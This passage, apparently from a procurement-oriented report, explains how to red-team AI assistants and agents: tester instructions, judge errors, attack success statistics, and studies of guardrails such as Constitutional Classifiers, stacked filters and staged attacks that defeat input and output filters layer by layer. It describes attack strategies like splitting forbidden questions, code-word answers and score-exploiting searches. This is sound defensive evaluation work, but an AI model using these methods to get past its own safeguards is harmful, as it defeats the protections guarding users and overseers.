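Testers also need written instructions, and small choices in these may change what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) took five texts that organizations including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute had written for human testers. They had a language model revise each text to name one of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each version, and an automated method refined them. The researchers planned 22,500 attacks on five models with published weights and obtained 20,812 usable results, which another language model judged.

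| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate (percent of attempts) |
|---|---|
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0 / 14.9 / 19.2 |
| Harm named: broadly / more narrowly / as one specific harm | 18.3 / 16.1 / 17.3 |
| Examples of the target behavior: included / left out | 21.7 / 14.4 |
| Definition of harm: included / left out | 15.1 / 18.7 |

The effect of more detailed instructions varied by topic, which the averages don't show. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, attacks succeeded 13.9 percent of the time when the instructions asked for physical harm in general, but only 5.3 percent when they named one particular poison. Presumably the developers had trained the model hardest on such well-known dangers, and the broader requests led the attacker to subjects that were less well guarded. For psychological harm, attacks succeeded most often with the most specific instructions.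 A supplier could therefore get a low success rate, without obviously cheating, by writing narrow instructions about the most notorious dangers.

No people took part in this experiment, and Feffer and colleagues say that simulations can't replace studies with human testers, who may ignore a badly worded page and use their own judgment. The results for examples and definitions are also less certain than the others, because those features varied only among the five original texts, which differ in many other ways. Together, the four properties explain only about 6 percent of the variation in the results.

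The headquarters office should at least keep the instructions for an exercise with its results, because including examples in them was associated with 50% more successes and the office's decision may depend on a single scenario. The researchers go further and conclude that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without the instructions, which seems too strong to me for differences of this size.

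The office can also give testers two versions of the instructions. Half the testers might receive a short page with the attacker's goals, the access they have and the rules of conduct. The others would get the same page plus a few attacks that worked on other products. If the two groups break different scenarios, using only one version would have missed some of the weaknesses.

The finding on definitions creates a small problem for an office, which needs an exact definition of success but may get fewer successes if the testers study one. The staff assistant's goals are short enough to avoid this, since "get a personnel file to an outside address" needs no taxonomy. For the must-refuse list, the office can give testers the requests and leave the detailed criteria to the judge. Vague definitions are also a problem, since participants in the NIST exercise reportedly found some of the official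 harm categories too loosely defined to use.

### Hours, turns and rewards

Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, 38 of them with human attackers. Engagements ran from thirty minutes to two weeks, and participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals. Half an hour is enough to find out whether a product has an obvious weakness, but finding a combination like the one in ChatGPT Agent takes days, including time to learn how the product works.

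The office should let testers continue a conversation for as long as a real user could, and start a new one whenever they like, because a model that has refused once may keep refusing for the rest of the session. Each message counts as an attempt, so a five-message jailbreak uses five of the authorized user's 200 prompts. Judging by the 325 responses OpenAI reviewed, GAO's investigators needed more than 200 prompts on at least one chatbot, so the office's limit is fairly tight.

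An outsider can approximate a conversation with the assistant by sending several emails in one thread over a few days. The test has to run long enough to allow this, and if the product retains memory between sessions, the test account must retain it too.

The way testers are paid affects where they look for weaknesses. If the office paid a fixed sum for every success, a sensible tester would find one weakness and use it in twenty easy scenarios. A prize for the most successes, as in many public contests, has the same effect and gives testers a reason to hide good ideas from each other. I would pay testers by the hour, with a bonus for the first success in each scenario and a smaller one for a new technique in a scenario already broken. Testers who have shared their notes should split the bonus.

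Some red-team work is unpleasant. Kevin Walsh, who directs technology audits at GAO, said people lost sleep over the chatbot tests, according to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm while checking their results. An office that tests for disturbing answers should rotate the task and let people decline it.

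### Systems that hold sensitive material

Only people with the right clearance can attack a system that holds classified files, and few of them are experienced at breaking language models. The most skilled competitors in a public contest may be foreign nationals or unwilling to give their names. An office could wait a long time for a full team with both the clearance and the experience.

The office can split the work between specialists without clearance and cleared testers. The supplier sets up a copy of the product on an unclassified network, with the same model version, filter settings and tools but invented mail and files. The specialists attack the copy. The cleared testers then use the specialists' notes to adapt the most promising attacks to the real system. Before relying on the copy, the office should run a few dozen identical texts through both systems, because a different filter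 threshold or a missing tool would make the specialists' results misleading.

Even on the real system, testers shouldn't target real secrets. They can plant a fake personnel file and try to send it to an address the office controls, so that a successful attack doesn't cause a breach.

The office also needs to decide in advance how to classify the results. A list of working attacks on a classified system is probably sensitive itself, but the supplier's engineers can't repair faults they aren't allowed to read about. If none of them has a clearance, the office may have to reproduce each fault on the copy before they can repair it.

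### Four people and the staff assistant

The headquarters office's product runs on an unclassified network, so clearance is a smaller obstacle. The requirement provides four testers for three weeks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the software runs took the first week, leaving two weeks, or 320 working hours. The testers spend 16 of those hours on the authorized user's 200 prompts, which leaves four hours for each of the 76 scenarios that the software failed to break.

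The requirement allows 500 attempts per scenario, and the software has used all of them in those 76 scenarios. Any success the human testers have there comes after the agreed limit has been reached, and the supplier would be right to object if the office counted it. The office should have reserved perhaps 100 attempts per scenario for the testers before the software started. Because it didn't, it can only report their successes separately.

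Two testers work from the short page of instructions, and two others also see the texts that succeeded for the software. By the end, the testers claim success in three more scenarios. In two of these, a tester sends a series of emails over several days, each harmless-looking on its own. The software never tried this because it sent one email at a time. Both of these successes come from the pair without examples, though two are far too few to attribute the result to the instructions.

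The third claim is harder to settle. An email gave a false delivery date but no instructions to the assistant, and the assistant repeated the date in its summary. The tester counts this as a successful attack because the attacker's goal was to get a wrong date into a summary. The supplier replies that the assistant summarized the email correctly and that a careful clerk would have written the same thing.

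## Judging successes and calculating the attack success rate

The tester is right that the email with the false delivery date counts as a success under the office's wording of the goal. But the email contained no hidden instruction, so the guardrail had no prompt injection to stop. The office leaves the case out of the success rate and reports it separately. It also rewrites the goal for future tests so that a wrong date counts only if it contradicts a genuine email in the same mailbox.

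Few attempts need this much discussion, but a judge has to rule on every one. The requirement allows far more attempts than people can read, so software makes most of the rulings.

### How judges go wrong

Ordinary code is the most reliable judge when the forbidden outcome leaves a record. For three of the staff assistant's five goals, a short program can search the mail log for a message that should not be there. Such checks can still fail, as when Nasr and colleagues held a competition for human attackers and AgentDojo's automatic evaluation got some cases wrong, so people had to rule on participants' appeals.

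Code can't easily decide whether an answer about explosives is usable, so testers normally leave that to a language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that such models can judge badly. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, and one model-based judge picked out the responses that looked harmful. People then labeled 6,642 of those and found only 1,437, or 22 percent, to be harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) Four other judges then rated a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On average they were right less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

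The judges would do better on a complete set of responses, because the researchers left out plain refusals, which almost any judge recognizes. But testers count flagged responses as successes, so every response flagged by mistake inflates the attack success rate. Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

Judges also make different errors on different products. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect. If the true success rate is *a*, and the judge recognizes a share *t* of real successes and wrongly flags a share *f* of failures, then on average:

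measured rate = *t* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*)

In their example, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge correctly labels 80 percent of each system's outputs, but the measured success rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if the judge recognizes 76 percent of successes and counts 16 percent of failures as successes on one system, but 90 and 30 percent on the other. A supplier's measured rate could therefore be 14 points lower than a competitor's even though its system stops no more attacks.

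False alarms inflate the attack success rate more as the number of attempts grows, because one success is enough to count a scenario as broken. Suppose a judge independently misclassifies each failed attempt as a success 1 percent of the time. Over 500 failed attempts, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^500, or more than 99 percent. The test would then report nearly every scenario as broken, even if the guardrail had stopped every attempt. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, with small random changes to the wording, and keeps the response that the judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate by the judge's count but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

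### Searches that exploit the score

An automated search can learn which texts cause a judge to make errors, rather than relying on random ones. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ. The attacking model received a higher score the more likely the target was to print a certain phrase, and in one set-up it could choose the phrase as well as the text around it. It soon learned to repeat one string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised its score, but StruQ is meant to stop a model from obeying an order, and a model that echoes a repeated string hasn't necessarily obeyed one.

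The headquarters office's search could go wrong in a similar way. It gives partial credit when the assistant opens a personnel file, so it may settle on emails that give the assistant a legitimate reason to open the file but never lead it to send anything.

Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to rule out false alarms. An office can usually do the same, since it needs only one confirmed success per scenario. If the first flagged attempt is a false alarm, the search should resume where it stopped. Testers should also read a random sample of the attempts that the judge marked as failures, in case it missed some successes.

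When there are too many flagged responses to read, *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggests multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged attempts that really succeeded. For example, if the judge flags 200 of 1,000 attempts and people confirm 30 of a random 50 of those flagged, the precision is 60 percent and the estimated rate falls from 20 to 12 percent. This estimate still leaves out successes that the judge missed. Testers have to measure precision separately for each product and each attack method, because a figure from one may not hold for another.

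### Attempts, scenarios and attackers

To calculate an attack success rate, testers must choose what to divide the number of confirmed successes by. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. Their success rate was 3.2 percent of attempts, or 12.8 percent of submissions.

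The success rate changes even more when it is calculated per scenario. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts succeeded, but participants broke 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and participants broke all 37 scenarios.

The attack success rate also depends on how success is defined. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the action in about 16 percent of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. An office that wants to stop a personnel file from leaking, whether or not anyone notices, should use the 16 percent figure.

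The competition held by Nasr and colleagues shows why per-attempt success rates are a poor way to rank guardrails. More than 500 people competed in 40 challenges. A success earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens in the attack text, and the person with the shortest working text on a challenge also won $200, so participants had a reason to keep trying after they had succeeded. The organizers gave the models false names and didn't tell participants that there might be a guardrail. For each of five guardrails, they published results for one AgentDojo scenario on six model configurations, with the guardrail on and off.

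Thirty-five of the resulting 60 rates are below 5 percent. The rate was higher with the guardrail on in 17 of the 30 pairs. For example, 23.8 percent of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 9.3 percent without it. PromptGuard is a filter that can only block text, so it is very unlikely to have made any given attack more likely to work. The difference must come from who was attacking and what they chose to submit.

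The prize for short texts could cause this. Suppose that 10 of 100 attempts succeed, and one successful attacker then submits 50 shortened versions of the same text, 30 of which work. The rate rises from 10 to 27 percent, although nobody has found a new weakness. If a beginner then sends 200 attempts that all fail, the rate drops to 11 percent. Timing can also distort the rate. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that the rate for OpenAI's o3 may be inflated because the model was added to that competition late, presumably after the attackers had practiced for weeks.

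Per-attempt rates are more useful when models receive similar attention from attackers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, most models drew between 130 and 160 attackers, and the ranking stayed largely the same throughout. The researchers conclude that the differences in rates reflect the models themselves. That seems fair for the gap between 0.5 and 8.5 percent, but less so for models next to each other in the ranking.

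### People and software on 29 scenarios

Nasr and colleagues compared people with their search attack on 29 scenarios, counting a scenario separately for each combination of guardrail and model. In every scenario, at least one person succeeded. The search attack succeeded in 69 percent of them, with 800 queries per scenario.

The comparison favors the human attackers, because hundreds of participants may have attacked the same scenario while the search ran only once on each. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The 100 percent figure therefore combines the successes of many people, and an office that hires four testers shouldn't expect to match it.

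Nasr and colleagues report that participants beat every challenge, yet five of the 60 published rates are 0.0 percent. One is for MELON on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other four are for GPT-5 at two reasoning settings, with and without Protect AI's filter. Rounding could explain this, since one success in more than 2,000 attempts would appear as 0.0. The two results may also define success differently. The competition's scoring required the assistant to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's, while the main comparison required only the attacker's. The tables give percentages without the numbers of attempts and successes, so readers can't check either explanation. The claim that participants beat every challenge is plausible but less certain than the paper suggests. Testers can avoid such doubts by publishing counts next to their percentages.

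### From one attempt to 500

A buyer can convert a per-attempt rate into a per-scenario rate by assuming that every attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of at least one success in *K* attempts is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. The staff assistant's supplier reported that 0.4 percent of attacks succeeded. Over 500 attempts, this gives 1 − 0.996^500, or about 87 percent. Attackers would break about 69 of the 80 scenarios, but the requirement allows four.

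The answer depends heavily on how evenly the weakness is spread across scenarios. Suppose attacks succeed 8 percent of the time in four scenarios and never in the other 76. The average is again 0.4 percent, but 500 attempts would break only those four scenarios, and the product would pass. If attackers merely repeat themselves, an average of 0.4 percent can produce a result of at most 87 percent, and any unevenness lowers the result. Attackers who learn from their failures can exceed 87 percent.

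Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for unevenness by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the success rates of different goals. If attackers have reached a share *s* of the goals within *n* attempts each, the estimated share after *N* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *s*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

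α comes from the fitted curve and is small when many goals have a probability of success near zero. If testers broke half the scenarios in 100 attempts and α is 0.4, they should expect to break 74 percent in 500. From 100 attempts per goal, the method predicted results at 1,000 attempts with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The method suits attacks made of independent attempts, but not a search that improves as it goes. It also assumes that no goal is impossible, so it would give the wrong answer if an office had made some goals impossible with limits in code.

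Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, random changes to the wording did worse than a trained attacking model on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Two attack success rates are therefore comparable only if the attackers had the same number of attempts.

Researchers don't always follow this rule. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a paper by Huang and colleagues that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own attack and 31 percent for GCG. The new attack was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, while GCG was scored on only one. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 requests from another study and sent each one to Llama 2 7B 50 times without any jailbreak, with the model set to give highly varied answers. The judge found at least one success for 83 percent of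 the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study had reached 88 percent on that model, though with a slightly different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. This is a good reason for an office to review its own must-refuse list before the test.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) measures how reliable attacks are by counting only those that succeed every time. An attack that works 30 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in six attempts, but less than a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding in all six. This stricter measure may help the supplier's engineers choose which faults to study first, but a single success still counts as a successful attack in acceptance testing.

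### What 80 scenarios can establish

Suppose that testers break none of the 80 scenarios. If the true rate were *r*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *r*)^80, which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3.7 percent. Testers can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than about 3.7 percent. Dividing 3 by the number of scenarios gives a quick approximation of this bound. The bound applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the supplier tried one old text per scenario, a better attacker might still break half the scenarios.

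The staff assistant's requirement allows at most four losses in 80, which is a measured rate of 5 percent with a 95 percent interval of about 2 to 12 percent. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 5 percent, the office would have to see no losses in a test of this size. An office that sets its limit on the true rate will therefore need a much larger test or a much better product.

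Even these intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they treat the scenarios as independent. Many of the office's scenarios share a task, and a trick that works for one goal may well work for others in the same task. An imperfect interval is still better than none, though reporting none is the usual practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

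### The cost in ordinary work

Nasr and colleagues also measured utility on all of AgentDojo's tasks, not only the scenarios they attacked. The table gives utility as the percentage of legitimate tasks completed.

| Added guardrail | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 72 | 57 | 73 |
| Spotlighting | 75 | 76 | 39 | 68 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73 | 75 | 54 | 79 |
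| Protect AI | 39 | 42 | 29 | 34 |
| PIGuard | 39 | 54 | 31 | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72 | 77 | 58 | 68 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 61 | 51 | 58 |
| MELON | 58 | 66 | 58 | 60 |

With Protect AI's filter, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39 percent of the tasks instead of 74 percent, and the search attack still succeeded in 90 percent of the scenarios. PIGuard resisted the search attack better than any other guardrail, but it reduced Gemini's task completion just as much. An assistant that does half the work has fewer chances to do harm, so some of PIGuard's apparent strength may come from tasks that the assistant never finished.

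Nasr and colleagues write that all the filters substantially harm utility. The table doesn't support this for PromptGuard, which lowered Gemini's utility by only two points and made little difference on the other models. PromptGuard also did little to stop the search. Prompting defenses usually reduced utility only slightly, but Spotlighting cut Llama's from 57 to 39 percent, so a buyer can't assume that adding a few lines of protective wording will leave utility intact. The undefended models failed a quarter or more of the tasks, and without that baseline a buyer might blame the guardrail for all the failures.

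### Results for the staff assistant

The headquarters office's testers now run their 100 legitimate tasks. (All the figures here are invented.) The assistant completes 96 with the guardrails off but only 81 with them on, including three of the ten tasks meant to provoke unnecessary refusals. The software succeeded in just four scenarios against this version, but the version fails the requirement for another reason, which is that it interferes with too much work.

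The supplier responds by making the filter less strict. It reports that it tried one text from its fixed attack set in each of the 80 scenarios and none succeeded. The office repeats the whole test on the revised version, this time giving the software 400 attempts per scenario and reserving the other 100 for people.

| | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate tasks completed | 81 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
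| Tasks meant to provoke refusals | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Supplier's fixed attack set | Not run | 0 of 80 |
| Scenarios broken by software | 4 of 80 | 30 of 80 |
| Further scenarios broken by people | 2, after the budget ran out | 12 |

The revised version meets both utility requirements. On its first pass, the software reports 33 broken scenarios, but the testers find that three are false alarms, and further attempts don't break them. The remaining 30 give an attack success rate of 38 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 28 to 48 percent. The base model hasn't changed, so the testers can compare these 30 scenarios with the 52 that the software broke with the guardrails off. The guardrails still help, but much less than before.

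People then break 12 of the remaining 50 scenarios. Their lower success rate doesn't mean that they are worse attackers than the software, because the software went first and had already broken the easier scenarios. Together, they break 42 of the 80 scenarios, or 53 percent, while the requirement allows 5 percent. The supplier's figure of zero is also accurate, but only for 80 old texts that nobody revised.

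The testers made about 28,000 attempts in all. If they count only the first success in each scenario, the supplier could truthfully advertise that 99.85 percent of the attacks failed.

Each goal appears in 16 scenarios, and the attackers achieved some goals much more often than others. They put a wrong date in a summary in 14 scenarios, placed a link in an answer in 11 and sent a colleague a false order in 8. They sent out a personnel file in 5 and the contents of a mailbox in 4.

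## Guardrails that have held up better, and their limits

Attackers broke 42 of the staff assistant's 80 scenarios, and adaptive attacks have beaten twelve published defenses, but some guardrails may still be worth paying for. Some filters have withstood thousands of hours of paid attacks with few known failures, and some rules in ordinary code don't depend on the model's behavior. Both kinds of guardrail cover a narrower range of harms than a supplier's summary may suggest.

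### Filters for one dangerous subject

Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers, two filters that screen prompts and answers, to keep its models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on universal jailbreaks, meaning single methods that get detailed answers to nearly every question on a subject. Making such a weapon takes many steps, and a beginner can't tell when an answer is wrong, so a method that works on only a few questions is much less useful. In the paper's example, an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6 percent. This treats the steps as independent, though, and an attacker who fails at one step can try another jailbreak or go to a library.

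The filters learn from examples that other models write:

1. Anthropic's staff draw up a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. It allows explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions on both kinds of subject and answers them.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and wraps some of them in known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
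4. The input filter, itself a language model, learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It also learns to block prompts that try to set up a secret code for the answer.
5. The output filter learns to estimate, after every token, whether the finished answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software cuts the answer off.

Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to try to make a prototype answer ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a working method. About 183 people took part actively. They spent 4,720 hours by the best estimate, but the total could be as low as 3,242, so Sharma and colleagues claim only "over 3,000". None of the 113 reports the attackers submitted contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. Many partial successes came from exploiting the grading. Some attackers asked harmless-sounding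 versions of the questions, and others got very long answers that earned points for their length.

One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the filter had flagged the answer. The researchers didn't count it against the filters. An acceptance tester should count such a case, because attackers can exploit errors in the installed product.

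The prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public site, which would make it useless in an office. Anthropic then built a more lenient version for chemical weapons only. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and needed 23.7 percent more computing. The guarded model refused more than 95 percent of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 14 percent without the filters. But the red-teamers had spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, not this version. Refusals rose more noticeably for harmless chemistry questions, which a chemical-defense unit would ask every day.

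### What the public challenge broke

In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model through eight levels, each with its own forbidden question. The Decoder reported that someone had passed all eight within six days, after participants had spent about 3,700 hours and sent 300,000 messages. According to an unofficial summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, four people passed every level. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* acknowledges that the results included one universal jailbreak.

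The filters can fail, but breaking them took far more work than breaking MetaSecAlign, which often took only a few dozen queries. However, the attacks on the filters sought a universal jailbreak, which is a harder goal.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected to the goal itself. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have shown a worrying gap. His objection is especially relevant to a defense buyer because a spy who wants one officer's home address needs only one good answer, while a terrorist who wants to make nerve gas may need dozens. An office should use "no universal jailbreak" as its standard only for harms that require many answers.

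### A cheaper successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of the first design. Attackers could split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces, for example across a computer program, and have the model reassemble them. They could also have the model answer in code words, which the output filter couldn't recognize because it checked the output without the prompt. Both tricks make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74 percent on a set of hard science questions, but only 32 and 49 percent under two attacks of this kind. The gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find versions that weaken the model less.

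They responded with an exchange classifier, a filter that reads the model's answer together with the prompt. Because this filter needed a lot of computing, they then put a lighter one in front of it. In the final system, the first check is a linear probe, which takes the numbers the guarded model computes as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up. This requires almost no extra computing. If the total is high enough, as it was for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a small language model also examines the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the small model's.

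The table compares four systems. An attack is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Red-team queries | Serious attacks found | Refusals (percent of customer traffic) | Computing (first design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038 | 150 |
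| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036 | 28 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050 | 3.5 |

The savings in computing are large and easy to verify. The gain in security is less certain because testers found few serious attacks. If the final system had been no better than the first design, testers would have expected about four serious attacks in 198,000 queries, but would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The guarded models, questions and bounties also changed between tests, which makes the results harder to compare.

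Nobody in the bounty program found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, according to the abstract of the conference version of *Constitutional Classifiers++*. But a footnote that matters more to a buyer than the table reports that experts outside the program did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues report 1,736 hours of attacks without a universal jailbreak, but they don't report any further attempts by the same outside experts.

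US program offices can't readily buy this system while the department's exclusion of Anthropic stands, but other suppliers use similar designs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an OpenAI system whose first filter checks only whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic, such as biology, before a filter that uses more compute examines it. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, so a contractor that resells a closed model has to ask the developer to add one.

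### How much harder attacks have become

Outside testers have seen similar progress. The UK AI Security Institute reported in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* that experts needed 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. But the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours in six months. That is a real improvement, but seven hours is less than one working day. The headquarters office has budgeted about 480 hours for its four testers, and a foreign intelligence service could spend far more.

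The improvement is also uneven. Davies reports that unlocking help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Suppliers have evidently put most of their effort into a few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic. A ministry's must-refuse list may mostly cover other subjects, such as troop movements or personnel records, for which nobody has trained a special filter. So the office can't assume that a supplier's results on biological weapons apply to its own list.

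Davies's comparison, like the public competition against 22 AI agents, gives little reason to expect more capable models to resist attacks better. Scores on capability tests explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to engineering work aimed at safety.

### Stacking filters, and taking the stack apart

Buyers who can't get one very good filter may hope that several ordinary ones will be enough. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested this with 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They first picked five effective attacks, then looked for combinations of defenses that stopped those attacks without making ordinary answers worse.

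The most secure combination tested runs two filters on the prompt, adds a safety reminder, and runs three more filters on the answer. It cut the attacks' success rates by 97.4 percent on average. It also lowered the quality of ordinary answers by 9.2 percent, added about two seconds to each reply, and required extra models with 43 billion parameters in all. A much lighter combination of two input filters, PromptGuard and WildGuard, cut success rates by 86.7 percent and added no measurable delay.

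The second filter adds less protection than one might expect. Alone, PromptGuard cut attack success by 54 percent and WildGuard by 80 percent. If their mistakes were unrelated, the two together should have cut it by roughly 91 percent. The actual reduction was smaller, which suggests that they tend to miss some of the same attacks, and so an office gains more from filters that work in different ways than from several of one type.

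Luo and Han measured these reductions on two old models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, but got similar results when they repeated the test on GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. On the newer models, the most secure combination wrongly rejected about 8 percent of 250 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Without filters, the models rejected none. The headquarters office tests for the same fault with its ten tasks meant to provoke refusals.

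The study's main limit is that nobody adapted the attacks to the filters. Luo and Han chose the attacks by how well they worked on unguarded models, and each attack was a single message.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026), in *STACK*, couldn't take apart the closed systems of Anthropic or OpenAI, so they built their own from published parts, with Qwen3-14B as the guarded model. In the best version, Google's small Gemma 2 9B filtered both inputs and outputs after being shown a few examples of harmful and harmless text. An attack called PAP, which rewords requests to make them persuasive, never succeeded against this version on ClearHarm, a set of unmistakably dangerous requests.

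Their staged attack succeeded on 71 percent of the same requests. It has a separate component for each layer. One piece of text gets the prompt past the input filter, a rewording gets the model to answer, and another piece of text, which the model repeats in its answer, gets the answer past the output filter. The staged attack did worse than PAP against the unguarded model, so a tester who chose attacks by their success on unguarded models, as Luo and Han did, would have chosen PAP and reported that the defense blocked every request.

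The attackers could see which layer had blocked each attempt, so they could defeat the layers one at a time. McKenzie and colleagues say that the interface of Claude Opus 4 also revealed which layer had acted. A supplier can make such an attack harder by returning the same refusal, after the same delay, whichever layer acted. This wouldn't stop it completely. When the researchers developed the attack on a similar system without querying the target, it still succeeded on 33 percent of requests.

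McKenzie and colleagues had also set their filters to refuse 15 percent of harmless requests, far more than most offices would tolerate, so a usable version of the system would probably have done worse. The results don't transfer directly to Anthropic's filters, which had far more training for their subject. The two teams also disagree about whether the output filter should read the prompt. McKenzie and colleagues decided against it because text that fools the input filter might then fool the output filter too. Cunningham and colleagues found fewer serious attacks when their filter did read the prompt, but they tested it mostly with people, not with a staged search. An office buying either design should ask for a staged attack on the whole product.

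### A filter made of ordinary code

All these filters are models, so the right wording can fool them. A filter that only compares strings of characters doesn't interpret wording. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested one in April 2026 along with eight other configurations. They hid three invented secrets, including a login token, in the system prompt of Gemini 2.5 Pro. A second copy of the model then tried to extract them, sending ten messages per round and revising them after each round. (The paper calls this prompt injection, but the attacker is the user, so it is closer to a jailbreak.)

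Five configurations relied on protective wording or an input filter, and all five eventually gave up nearly everything. The input filter lasted 39 rounds, and a plain list of security rules lasted 49. Marking the user's text with tags lasted 84 rounds, telling the model to rank its system prompt above the user lasted 247, and repeating the rules at both ends of the prompt lasted 277. A tester limited to the 500 attempts per scenario that the headquarters office allows would have seen only the input filter and the plain list of rules fail.

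The output filter blocked any answer that contained a piece of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report that neither version with this filter leaked anything in 15,000 attacks, though the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000. They conclude that application code must enforce security, because the model is the component under attack. Several of them work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

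The zero shows that the filter's code worked, but not that the secrets were safe. The scoring program and the filter both looked for pieces of the system prompt, so the scorer could hardly find a leak in an answer that the filter had let through. If the model had spelled a secret backward or put it into a simple code, the filter would have passed the answer and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

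Another result gets less attention in the paper. When the researchers combined all the guardrails except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. The worst score was 0.10, and a single complete secret would have scored 0.30, so none of those attacks extracted a secret word for word. The leaks must have been fragments of instructions or the assistant's name. The guardrails that failed individually did much better together, at least against this attacker.

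A string filter can only block text whose exact wording or format is specified in advance, such as a password or a number in a fixed format. An office can also plant unique marker strings in its most sensitive files and block any message that contains one. But the filter can't catch an officer's illness described in new words, or the date of an exercise worked out from three harmless documents. For a password, it is usually better to follow the paper's other advice and never show it to the model. Ordinary software can store the password and log in for the assistant.

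In their review *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a safe final answer can hide unsafe steps in planning, memory or tool use. The office should therefore run the same check on every tool call, including outgoing messages, and not only on the reply to the officer.

### Keeping orders apart from data

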